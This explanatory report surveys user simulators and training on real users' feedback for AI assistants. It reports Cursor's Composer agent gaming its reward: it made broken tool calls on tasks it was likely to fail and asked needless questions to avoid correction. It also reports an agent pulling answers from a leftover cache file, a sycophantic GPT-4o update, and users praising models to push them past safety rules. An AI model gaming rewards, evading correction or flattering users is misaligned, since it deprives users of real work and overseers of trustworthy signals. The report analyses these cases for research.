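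Real conversations helped two other simulators, one of which used them as examples in its instructions and the other as training data. Both became more frustrated with the bad agent and accepted fewer recommendations, even when they had seen only conversations with the helpful one. This is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of bad agent, and an LLM judge estimated how frustrated the simulators were.

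The simulated customer in τ-bench has even less freedom. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that it can't decide it no longer wants what the brief describes. The length of a conversation is a poor measure of patience, because a user who is easily satisfied may also stop early. That could be why GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 had shorter conversations than people in the realsim study. The study also left out real conversations with fewer than four turns on a task, which excluded most of the people who gave up quickly.

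**Honest and prompt feedback.** Simulated users gave more positive feedback than real people did in customer service and everyday chats, and simulated programmers thanked the assistant more than real ones did. This is one of the most consistent findings, although outside customer service, part of the difference may be because the simulated users had better assistants. None of these studies tested what happens when users reply late or deliberately mislead the assistant.

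**Willingness to explain.** How much simulated users write compared with real ones depends on the task. In everyday chats, the role-played simulators wrote between two and 14 times as many words as people. In the shopping tasks, Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers wrote 13.4 words per turn, which is within the range of the human groups. A τ-bench brief contains everything the customer needs to know, so a talkative simulator has little to add.

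**Simulated users may keep the same goal when real users would change theirs.** The τ-bench experiments couldn't test this because the people in them also had a fixed brief. The studies of chat logs gave each simulator a goal taken from the whole conversation but did not report how often real users changed theirs. In the SWE-chat coding sessions, few users changed their goal partway through. Simulators that never change goals may be realistic for most coding sessions, but they would not prepare an assistant for the rest.

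For oversight, the most important assumption is that simulated users notice the same errors as real ones, and these studies don't test it. Gemini 3.1 Pro pointed out errors about as often as real programmers, but it may have pointed out different ones. A direct test would be to give simulators the Python tasks from Dissanayake and colleagues, in which people missed most of the hidden defects. If a simulator found nearly all of them, an assistant could train with it and never learn to make its mistakes easy for a person to see.

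## Simulators learned from real conversations, and the assistants they produce

Developers build role-played simulators from models trained to be helpful, clear and thorough, but many users are not like that. Learned simulators are trained on what real users wrote, which seems to produce assistants that people like better. Suh and colleagues trained the same small assistant with each kind of simulator, and people preferred the one trained with the learned simulator in 57.3% of comparisons.

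### Learning to write the user's side

Developers can train an assistant on chat logs by having a model read the conversation so far and learn to write the assistant's next response. *Flipping the Dialogue* instead trains the model to write the user's next message, so that it simulates a user. Logs don't include a description of what the user wanted, so GPT-4o summarised each user's intent. The summary lets developers direct the simulator towards a task, but it is general because the simulator could just repeat a summary that contained every detail.

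Let $z$ be the intent, $o_t$ the conversation up to the user's message number $t$, and $a_t$ the assistant's response. Training adjusts the simulator $U_\phi$ to minimise

$$-\sum_t \log U_\phi(u_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t, z),$$

which is low when the simulator gives a high probability to the message $u_{t+1}$ that the user really wrote. It learns to write the opening message from the intent alone.

In one conversation that Suh and colleagues used to train a simulator of this kind, the user wants to turn a website into a PDF. The assistant lists some steps, the user asks "Can you do that for me?", the assistant explains that it can't, and the user leaves. This conversation provides three training examples: the opening message, the follow-up question and the departure. The simulator learns to produce a special marker for the departure.

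*Flipping the Dialogue* trained its simulator, UserLM-8B, on about 344,000 English conversations from WildChat. The researchers started from a base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. The resulting simulator predicted users' messages better than one trained from a finished assistant. They then compared UserLM-8B with GPT-4o, which they instructed to write short, imperfect messages and reveal information gradually.

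| | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Words copied from the summary of the intent | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Leaving when the real user left (0–100) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote the text | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Staying in the user's role | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
| Keeping to the intent when offered something else | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |

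To test whether a simulator stayed in its role as the user, the researchers had it ask a multiple-choice question. The assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. When GPT-4o played the user, it gave an answer in 61% of cases, as if it were the assistant.

The choice of simulator also changed how well an assistant scored. On 65 mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6% as the assistant when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. *Flipping the Dialogue* presents the lower score as more realistic, but no people attempted the tasks. UserLM-8B passed on less of the required information than GPT-4o and often added requirements that weren't in the task, such as a name for the function. An assistant can fail a test because the simulated user never mentioned a requirement, so some of the drop may come from UserLM-8B's mistakes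 as a user.

### Profiles, states and ratings

Real messages can improve a simulator without any training. In *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o read the chats of 7,275 WildChat users and wrote a profile of each user as a list of up to 15 commands for the simulator, most with examples in the user's own words. One command is to repeat words for emphasis, as in "the most the most famous food". The examples are meant to prevent exaggeration, because simulators given only a description such as "you are an angry customer" tend to overact, and some add stage directions.

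An LLM judge compared simulated conversations with the real ones on five aspects of behaviour. Giving the simulator a user profile raised the share of matches from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched 93% of the time with or without a profile. The average for the other four aspects, which cover personality and style, rose from about 7% to only 33%.

Zhu and colleagues also gave these profiles to simulated customers in τ-bench, the customer-service test. They describe this setup as a realistic stress test. The agent's average success rate fell by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 points on shopping tasks, but the effect ranged from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3, depending on which model played the customer. The profiles are also based on how people write to a chatbot, which may differ from how they write to an airline.

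*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulator to work out the user's state of mind before writing. Given a news story and a profile of the reader, the simulator first writes states such as "empathy toward victims", then a comment that follows from them. An LLM judge scores each state for consistency with what the real person wrote, and reinforcement learning makes the simulator more likely to produce states that score well.

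Two of its developers, Wu and Khatua, explain in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* why they needed real data. They trained one model to reproduce 10,000 comments written by language models and another to reproduce about 10,000 written by people. The reward, which measured how close the model's comment was in meaning to the target, rose steadily on the synthetic comments but barely moved on the real ones. They also found that an open model, Qwen3-8B, could predict GPT-4o-mini's text almost as well as its own, but was much worse at predicting real comments. They conclude that synthetic data teaches a simulator to stay within a narrow range that all language models share.

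The reward on real comments may also have stayed flat because one post can attract mockery, sympathy and careful analysis, and the reward compares the model's comment with only one of them. Even a perfect simulator would often write a plausible comment that differed from the target. Scoring the state of mind instead of the exact comment may partly avoid this problem.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, October 2026) introduced simulators that also rate each response. Before writing the next message, the simulator produces a private thought, a rating from 1 to 5, a note of whether the assistant followed the instructions, and a reaction. To create the training data, Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred these four items from WildChat conversations. It labelled 14% of the users' reactions as criticism, 1% as praise and the rest as neutral, so a simulator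 that keeps thanking the assistant is unlike most of these users.

The trained simulators' ratings agreed more closely with real people's than those of role-played simulators of the same size. On the conversations that Dou and colleagues collected for SimulatorArena, the correlation was 0.38 for the smallest trained simulator and 0.24 for its role-played counterpart. For the largest pair, the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

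Using a simulator's own rating as the training reward, instead of an LLM judge, cut the computation by more than half and produced assistants that were about as good. However, Naous and colleagues told Gemini to consider only what a user could notice. That restriction is realistic for a user, but it makes the reward risky because an assistant is not penalized for mistakes that users overlook.

### Simulated developers based on real sessions

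Coding benchmarks also base simulated users on real people. *SWE-Together* (2026) turns recorded coding sessions into tasks for new agents. Its simulated user has the original developer's intent and intervenes only under conditions taken from the recording.

In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tested whether a simulated developer objects to the same things as the real one. They replayed recorded sessions with agents told either to avoid or to repeat the actions the real developer had objected to. The agent told to avoid those actions won 66.3% of the comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The simulator thus preserved some of the developer's objections, but the recordings can't show how that developer would have reacted to mistakes the original agent never made. In a separate study, 14 of 16 developers changed their ranking of agents after replaying their own sessions, although this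 doesn't establish that the new rankings were better.

Real developers also change how they communicate during a session. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant, classifying each message by whether it described the problem clearly and whether it suggested a cause. For example, if a program exports dates a day early, one developer might say so and suggest the time zone as the cause, while another might say only that the export looks off.

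Only 19% of the sessions that changed code opened with a clear description and a correct idea of the cause, and under 1% stayed that way for five turns in a row. Among sessions with at least five turns, the share was 2.8%. The researchers built a simulated developer whose style changes from turn to turn at the rates they had measured, and compared it with one that was always clear and correct. Three of the four agents tested with both did worse with the changeable developer. GPT-6-Astra's score, which is higher when an agent solves a task in fewer turns, fell from 0.656 to 0.580. Only Kimi K3 did better, with its score rising from 0.428 to 0.470.

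The style of these simulated developers is realistic, but their ability to notice errors probably isn't. Tests run after every turn, and the simulated developer uses the results to choose its next complaint. It can therefore raise an edge case that a real developer might never have found.

In tests of AutoInteract, practising over several turns improved the trained agent more than making the simulated user realistic did. AutoInteract's simulated users come from the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, and a program repeatedly rewrote the simulator's instructions so that its next message came closer to the real developer's. Li and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model without parts of this system. Removing the learned instructions and the user profiles lowered the model's average score on three benchmarks from 34.0 to 32.0. Training it on tasks given in a single message,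 with no conversation, lowered the average to 28.2. None of the tests involved people, so the benefit of realism with real developers could be larger.

### The same training with four simulated users

Suh and colleagues made the most direct comparison of learned and role-played simulators. They started with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open assistant, and trained a separate copy of it with each of four simulated users. The judges, their criteria and the training algorithm stayed the same. All four simulated users came from one model, Qwen2.5-14B:

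- The basic role-played user received an intent and wrote every message, including the first.
- Another role-played user took over after an opening message from a real WildChat user.
- The third also began with a real opening message and received one of several personas, such as an impatient user.
- The learned user began with a real opening message too, but had trained on WildChat users' messages.

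They then recruited 283 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person chose a topic for a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement, and worked on it with two assistants for at least five turns. At every turn, both assistants responded side by side without names, the participant picked the better response, and the conversation continued from there. With $W$ wins and $T$ ties in $n$ comparisons, an assistant's win rate was

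$$\frac{W + T/2}{n}.$$

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the basic role-played user, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the learned user, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the learned user, against trained with the basic role-played user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

The evidence didn't show that people preferred the assistant trained in roughly 100,000 conversations with the role-played user to the original. Training with the learned user produced a real but modest improvement. One participant found the resulting assistant "more personal and natural", while others thought its answers were too long or too literary, and some liked the untrained assistant because it got straight to the point.

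However, the 57.3% in the last comparison may partly reflect better opening messages, because the learned user's conversations, unlike the basic role-played user's, began with a real person's message. The study with people included only the basic role-played user, but an automated test included all four.

### How much real messages contribute

The automated test, WildBench, contains 1,024 real conversations that none of the simulators or assistants had trained on. The assistant writes the next response, and three LLM judges check it against a list of about 11 requirements specific to that conversation. Suh and colleagues also tested an assistant trained without a simulator. During training, it wrote the next response at each point in recorded WildChat conversations, and the usual judges scored only that response.

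| Training | Requirements met | Win rate against untrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-played user | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-played user, real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-played user, real opening and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Learned user, real opening | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Recorded conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% |

The basic role-played user and the learned user are 7.9 points apart on requirements met. Real opening messages account for 3.0 of those points and personas for another 1.1. The remaining 3.8 points, almost half the difference, are good evidence that the learned user's later messages also help.

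Training on recorded conversations, without simulation, did about as well as training with the learned user. The test favours this method because the assistant had practised exactly the same task, writing one response to a recorded conversation. Still, the result suggests that much of the benefit came from exposure to real users' messages. The assistant trained with the learned user did better in simulated conversations of several turns, where asking a question early can help later. Suh and colleagues didn't have people test the assistant trained on recordings.

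The advantage over the basic role-played user was largest in creative writing (12.9 points), role-playing games and stories (11.8) and editing (10.2). There was no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on those tasks depends mostly on the assistant's ability to solve problems. But training with the learned user also did not significantly improve numerical accuracy or code correctness over the untrained assistant. If the training couldn't improve these skills, the choice of simulator could have made little difference to them.

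### Tests with unfamiliar simulated users

Suh and colleagues also had the assistants talk to simulated users they hadn't trained with. One of these had learned from a later set of WildChat conversations, in which people talked mostly to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini. The numbers are the training judges' average scores out of 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with basic role-played user | Trained with role-played user and personas | Trained with learned user |
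|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-played | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Learned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Learned from later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The three trained assistants look equally good with the basic role-played user, so a developer who tests only with the simulated user from training would see no reason to prefer one. They differ with the learned users. The assistant trained with the learned user also did best with the role-played users, though it had never trained with them.

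These scores still overstate the quality of the role-play-trained assistant. With the later learned user, it scored 12 points higher than the untrained assistant, yet people showed no clear preference between the two. This may be because the same judges had scored it during training, and it had learned what they rate highly.

The two learned users were built with the same method from the same website's data, so the later one is not a fully independent test. The study with people is stronger evidence on this point because it used new participants and its own tasks.

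### Why the choice of partner matters

Suh and colleagues attribute their results to *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a model trains on and those it meets in use. An assistant that has practised with a predictable role-played user may respond badly to a confusing or annoyed message, making the conversation even less like those it trained on. The driver trained only on an expert's recordings has the same problem after leaving the road.

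If this is right, the harm should grow as a conversation continues. Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with the learned user to the one trained with a role-played user, in conversations that started from real opening messages. The gap between their scores stayed about the same in longer conversations with that role-played user. With the learned user, both assistants did worse in longer conversations, but the one trained with role-play declined faster. The study with people suggested the same pattern, but it had too few comparisons at each turn to be sure.

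The widening gap fits the explanation, but each point on the curve averages different conversations. Users in long conversations may have had harder requests or still been dissatisfied, and each assistant influences when the user leaves. Comparing both assistants on the same long conversations would be a cleaner test.

The effect of the simulator's size is also consistent with this. Suh and colleagues replaced the role-played user's model with newer, more capable ones of up to 32 billion parameters, and the resulting assistants didn't improve significantly. Increasing the learned user from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the share of requirements the assistant met from 61.5% to 64.8%, though the 7- and 14-billion versions were about equal. Presumably a larger learned user imitates real messages more closely, while a more capable role-player writes better ones. *Flipping the Dialogue* found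 a similar pattern: its 8-billion-parameter simulator beat its 1-billion one on all six measures in the first table, whereas GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini on only two.

These results don't establish that the simulated user has to be human-like. The learned user is also more varied and harder to satisfy, and an assistant might benefit from any partner with those qualities. The improvement from personas suggests that variety helps. To test whether human-likeness matters too, someone would have to train an assistant with a simulator that is just as varied and difficult but behaves unlike people. An experiment cited by Suh and colleagues offers some support for realism. In the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, an agent trained with a model of human play could coordinate with real people. Agents that train only with one another can develop private conventions that fail with human partners.

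A learned simulator can suffer from distribution shift too. It has learned how people responded to older versions of ChatGPT, but the assistant gradually stops writing like those versions as it trains. The simulator then has to react to responses unlike any in its data, and the assistant may learn to exploit its unrealistic reactions. Suh and colleagues suggest starting each simulation partway through a real conversation and continuing for only a few turns, or collecting new conversations with the trained assistant and updating the simulator. Short simulations would give the assistant less chance to learn that an early question can help later, and collecting new conversations would bring back some of the cost that simulation avoids.

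### CollabLLM's gains with a role-played user

CollabLLM was also trained with a role-played user, and people who worked with it rated their documents higher than people who worked with the untrained model did. Suh and colleagues took the instructions for their basic role-played user, the judges' criteria and much of their study design from CollabLLM, so the different outcome needs explaining.

The results may not conflict much, since CollabLLM's gain was close to what chance could produce and the interval around Suh and colleagues' 50.6% includes a small benefit.

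CollabLLM also trained a larger assistant, with examples from GPT-4o and a reward that accounted for each response's effect on later turns, whereas Suh and colleagues' assistant learned only from its own attempts, with the same credit for every response in a conversation. A role-played user may be good enough when the reward is more precise and the examples come from a stronger model.

The two studies also differed in what they could detect. CollabLLM's participants worked with one assistant throughout, so a good early question could improve the final document and its rating. In Suh and colleagues' study, both assistants continued from whichever response the participant had picked. If someone picked a helpful question and answered it, the other assistant saw the answer too, and if they picked an immediate draft instead, the question went unanswered. This design is good for finding which response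 people like at each turn, but it could hide much of the benefit that CollabLLM was designed to produce.

Retraining CollabLLM's assistant with a simulated user learned from real conversations, while changing nothing else, would show how much the assistant loses by training with a role-played user.

### Low similarity in customer service

The other apparent conflict concerns UserLM-8B. The User-Sim Index found that it resembled real people in τ-bench less than an ordinary GPT-4o with instructions did, but a simulator made in much the same way trained the better assistant.

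The kind of task explains much of this. UserLM-8B resembled people much better in everyday chats. A τ-bench customer has to follow a detailed brief, but these learned simulators trained with only a short summary of the intent. Suh and colleagues expect theirs to struggle with such long instructions too. They trained and tested their assistants on everyday requests and writing, not customer service, so their results don't show that a learned user would train a better airline agent. They point out that the conversations Zhou and colleagues collected in τ-bench could be a first step towards training simulated customers.

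Suh and colleagues compared their simulators' messages with real users' on nine measures. On some, such as meaning, length and when the conversation ends, the simulators closer to real users broadly produced better assistants. Similarity in average word length and capitalisation was unrelated to the quality of the assistant. An index that averages many behaviours could therefore give a high score to a simulator that is realistic only in ways that don't affect training. There were so few simulators that some of these relationships could be due to chance, so training an assistant and testing it remains the more reliable check.

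### How far the result extends

Naous and colleagues provide a partial replication. They started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter assistant that Suh and colleagues had used in a second round of tests, and both teams used WildBench. In each row of the table, both simulated users began with a real opening message, and a separate LLM judge supplied the reward.

| Requirements met on WildBench | Untrained | Role-played user | Learned user |
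|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 33.5% | 37.8% | 42.9% |
| Naous and colleagues | 28.8% | 39.8% | 40.6% |

The learned user's advantage was 5.1 points in the earlier work and 0.8 in the later one. A simulator that also rated the assistant's responses brought the score to between 41.1% and 41.4%. All the learned simulators in the later work beat the role-played user in the table, but by less than 2 points. The standard deviation across repeated tests of a single assistant was as high as 1.0 point. Naous and colleagues used a smaller simulator, with 4 billion parameters instead of 14 billion, and rewarded each response separately. Either change could have narrowed the gap. They did not test the trained assistants with people.

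Suh and colleagues trained each assistant only once per simulator, and their intervals cover variation between conversations but not between training runs. Repeating the training could therefore change the results by more than the intervals suggest. All the conversations were in English, and the largest assistant had 3 billion parameters. Current assistants are far more capable and might already handle messages that a small model misinterprets, in which case training with the learned user would help them less. But they also take on longer tasks, where a small disadvantage at each turn can add up to a larger one.

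People in the study wrote blog posts, creative pieces and personal statements, and most of what they judged was a matter of taste. They didn't have to find hidden mistakes, and Suh and colleagues didn't measure whether the assistants carried out corrections properly. An assistant could win more comparisons because its writing feels personal and still return to purchase prices two drafts after the transport officer has mentioned the leases. Researchers could test for this by asking each assistant for the same change and counting how often the change remains in the final draft.

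## Training on real users' corrections

A company with a widely used product can train on real users' reactions instead of simulated ones. These reactions are often ambiguous, and most users don't intend them as feedback.

| What the user does | What the developer may conclude | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the model's edit | The edit was right | Nobody checked it |
| Deletes or rewrites the edit | The edit was wrong | The user's plans changed |
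| Complains in the next message | The response was poor | The request left something out |
| Gives a thumbs-up | The response was good | The response was flattering |

### Accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, first trained this way on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

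$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

Training therefore teaches the model to stay silent unless a suggestion has at least a 25% chance of acceptance.

To improve the average reward $J$, Cursor estimates how it changes with the model's parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\,R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\right],$$

where $s$ is the state of the code, $a$ the suggestion and $R$ the reward. The average covers suggestions from the current model, so after each update the old reactions no longer fit. Reactions to the model in training are called *on-policy* data. To get them, Cursor has to release each new version to users, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per round, including collecting the data. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day.

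The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). Programmers mostly benefited from seeing fewer unwanted suggestions.

### A new coding agent every five hours

In 2026, Cursor applied a similar method to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

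1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to users.
2. Software in the editor records how they respond, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. Cursor uses the rewards to adjust the model's parameters.
4. It runs the new version through automated tests to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

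The short cycle keeps the data almost entirely on-policy. The rewards are still noisy, so each update needs many interactions, which limits the method to companies with a lot of users. The method is also unusual. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, describes most user feedback as being used offline, where developers extract it from old logs for a later round of training.

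Cursor tested the result in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions. The company reported that the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. It gave no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures both improved, which makes a real improvement more likely, but users may also be less annoyed because the agent is faster. A kept edit also isn't necessarily a good one. In the SWE-chat sessions, more of the agent's code survived when users let it write nearly everything.

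Jackson and colleagues argue that the user is the hardest part of a coding agent's environment to simulate. A developer can copy the computer that runs the agent's commands quite faithfully, but any model of the user introduces errors. The comparisons of simulated and real users support this. Training on real users removes those errors, but developers still have to turn what people do into a reward.

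### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer learned two ways to exploit that reward. A coding agent reads files and runs commands through *tool calls*, which have to follow a set format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer never received a negative reward for a task that contained one. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

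Suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses 1 point, and the agent has a 20% chance of success (invented numbers). A proper attempt scores $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ points on average, while a broken call scores 0. This difference is enough to explain the broken calls without assuming intent, though Cursor describes them as deliberate. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

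The other case involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. A response that only asked a question couldn't lose points for a bad edit, so Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor does want the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalized asking, however often Composer did it. The share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Cursor hasn't published the new formula.

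Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, which works well for Tab because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. But someone who asks an agent for a change and gets a needless question is still waiting for the change.

This second case matters for oversight because Composer's questions protected it from correction. A user can't reject an edit that doesn't exist. Yet asking questions looks like welcoming correction, and CollabLLM's developers scored assistants on it. The transport officer thought to mention the leases only after seeing purchase prices in the draft. If the model had asked about the report's length and layout instead of writing a draft, its wrong assumption could have stayed hidden longer. Needless questions can also tire users, as approval prompts do.

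Counting a model's questions is therefore a poor measure of whether it is open to correction. A better test would be to give the model different answers to the same question and check whether its next edit changes. If the edit stays the same, the question was probably unnecessary.

Jackson and colleagues also argue that real users make gaming easier to catch, because a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas people who need working code will complain. But users complain only about problems they notice, and the company credits monitoring, not complaints, with revealing the needless questions. Monitoring can catch cheating in simulations too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a simulated task in which the agent had to rebuild a deleted feature and recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. Cursor found this with automated monitoring tools.

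### Learning from the user's next message

Reducing a user's complaint to a single number loses most of the information in it. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use the whole message. Their method relies on the fact that a model can often improve its answer after reading the user's reply.

Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y$ the model's response and $o$ the user's next message. The researchers show the model $x$ and $o$ together, with a note that $o$ is a future message to use as guidance. They don't ask for a new response. Instead, they calculate how likely this better-informed version of the model would have been to write each token of the original response. The training signal for token $i$ is

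$$A_i = \log p_i^{\text{after}} - \log p_i^{\text{before}},$$

where $p_i^{\text{before}}$ is the token's probability when the model knows only the conversation and the response up to that point, and $p_i^{\text{after}}$ is its probability once the model has also seen the user's message. If the user's message makes the token more likely, $A_i$ is positive and training reinforces the token. If it makes the token less likely, training discourages it.

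For example, suppose a user asks whether water is wet and requests only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet" and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Given the complaint, the model would be much less likely to continue after "YES", so training discourages the extra words but not the answer. When the user's next message is unrelated, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an email, the probability of the original response is almost the same with or without that message, so training barely changes the model.

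Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on about 50,000 such exchanges from 14,000 WildChat conversations. They used either a curated collection, which keeps the roughly 3% of conversations with signs of feedback, or a random sample. The table shows scores for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | General requests (AlpacaEval) | Exact instructions (IFEval) | Maths and code (ArenaHard) | Creative writing (ArenaHard) | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
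|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Curated conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but appear on every test with the curated data. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval and lost 1.2 on maths and code. When the researchers instead trained it to copy the recorded ChatGPT responses, its AlpacaEval score halved, from 37.9 to 18.9, so the improvement didn't come from imitating ChatGPT.

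The method can teach only what the model can infer from the complaint, and models often fail to use even accurate feedback. It also doesn't separate complaints that apply to everyone from those that apply to one person, like the officer's comment about leases. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real complaints and corrections, it classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone who might ask the same question.

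One solution is to adapt a separate copy of the model to each user. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this with simulated users, one of whom liked short, casual summaries for beginners. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the adapted model's summaries to the original's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 interactions more than 95%. When the preference reversed after 250 interactions, the model quickly adapted to the new one. However, the same language model played the user and judged the summaries, and its preferences were perfectly consistent, so adapting to a real person would probably take longer.

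### Meta's rewrites and user profiles

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta and Johns Hopkins University tried two other methods, which they call reinforcement learning from human interaction. They first had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat. About 27% opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, 27% asked again with feedback, 5% asked again without feedback, and 1% praised the response. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages asked again with feedback.

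In the first method, the model reads the feedback, rewrites the response that prompted it, and is then trained to prefer the rewrite. The second method needs no feedback on the response. A language model summarises the user's earlier conversations in a short profile, the model in training writes 64 candidate responses, and a separate reward model scores them for that user. The model in training then learns to prefer the highest-scoring candidate to the lowest-scoring one.

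The trained models all started from Llama-3.1-8B. OpenAI's o3 evaluated them by comparing their responses with ChatGPT's original ones, judging as the user might.

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's response |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| New responses written without the feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 52.0% |
| Rewards that ignore the user's profile | 47.9% |
| Rewards that use the user's profile | 51.3% |

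Most of the improvement came without using the feedback, which added 5.7 points to a gain of 13.8. In a small study, ten people compared responses and preferred Meta's two versions to the untrained model in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases.

The rewrites also needed heavy filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original response, along with other low-quality examples. Users pointed out the faults, but this automated scoring strongly influenced which corrections the model learned. Without the filters, the gain on the same kind of evaluation fell from 23.4 points to 2.5.

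Variety among users also helped. Training on conversations from 1,268 people gave better results than training on a similar amount of data from ten people.

The experiment only partly tested learning from real reactions. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept the users' messages but replaced the assistant's responses with new ones from Llama, so some complaints may refer to faults that the new responses didn't have. The researchers also had no public record of people correcting difficult mathematics, so they simulated users who pointed to the faulty step without giving the answer. Training on 10,000 of these errors raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

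### How useful is feedback in chat logs?

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, also found that most user messages in long conversations contain feedback. They labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand, and 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth turn on contained feedback. GPT-4o-mini, however, detected only 36% of the feedback messages in their full set of hand-labelled conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

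Praise was rare and not always a sign of a good answer. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, and some users praised the model for not refusing something inappropriate. In another collection, from a website where people compare chatbots, many users praised the model to encourage it to break its safety rules. A developer who rewards every response that users praise would reinforce those responses too.

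Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints helps in training. GPT-4o-mini wrote new versions of responses that users had complained about, either from the original request alone or from the request and the complaint. Two older 7-billion-parameter models learned to copy the new versions. These are the results with WildChat data.

| New responses written | Vicuna on MT-Bench | Mistral on MT-Bench | Vicuna on WildBench | Mistral on WildBench |
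|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| With the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint improved results on MT-Bench, which has short questions written by researchers, but worsened them on WildBench, which has longer requests from real users. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that training a model to guess unspoken wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely.

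Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the evaluation instead. In some cases in their test with planted errors, only the revision made with feedback fixed the error. An LLM judge preferred that revision in 80.9% of these cases when a small model wrote the revisions, but in only 54.6% when a stronger model did. The judge could recognise the errors when the original and damaged responses were otherwise nearly identical, preferring the original at least 96% of the time. It seems to overlook errors when the responses also differ in style.

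This is a serious problem for any method that lets a model judge corrections, including Meta's filter if its reward model has the same weakness. But it doesn't fully explain Liu and colleagues' results. GPT-4 scored both of their benchmarks, and using complaints raised scores on one and lowered them on the other. A general bias against corrected responses would not produce that pattern.

### What real users reward, and what they miss

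In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because the update had made the model *sycophantic*, or too ready to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. It said the ratings had probably made sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

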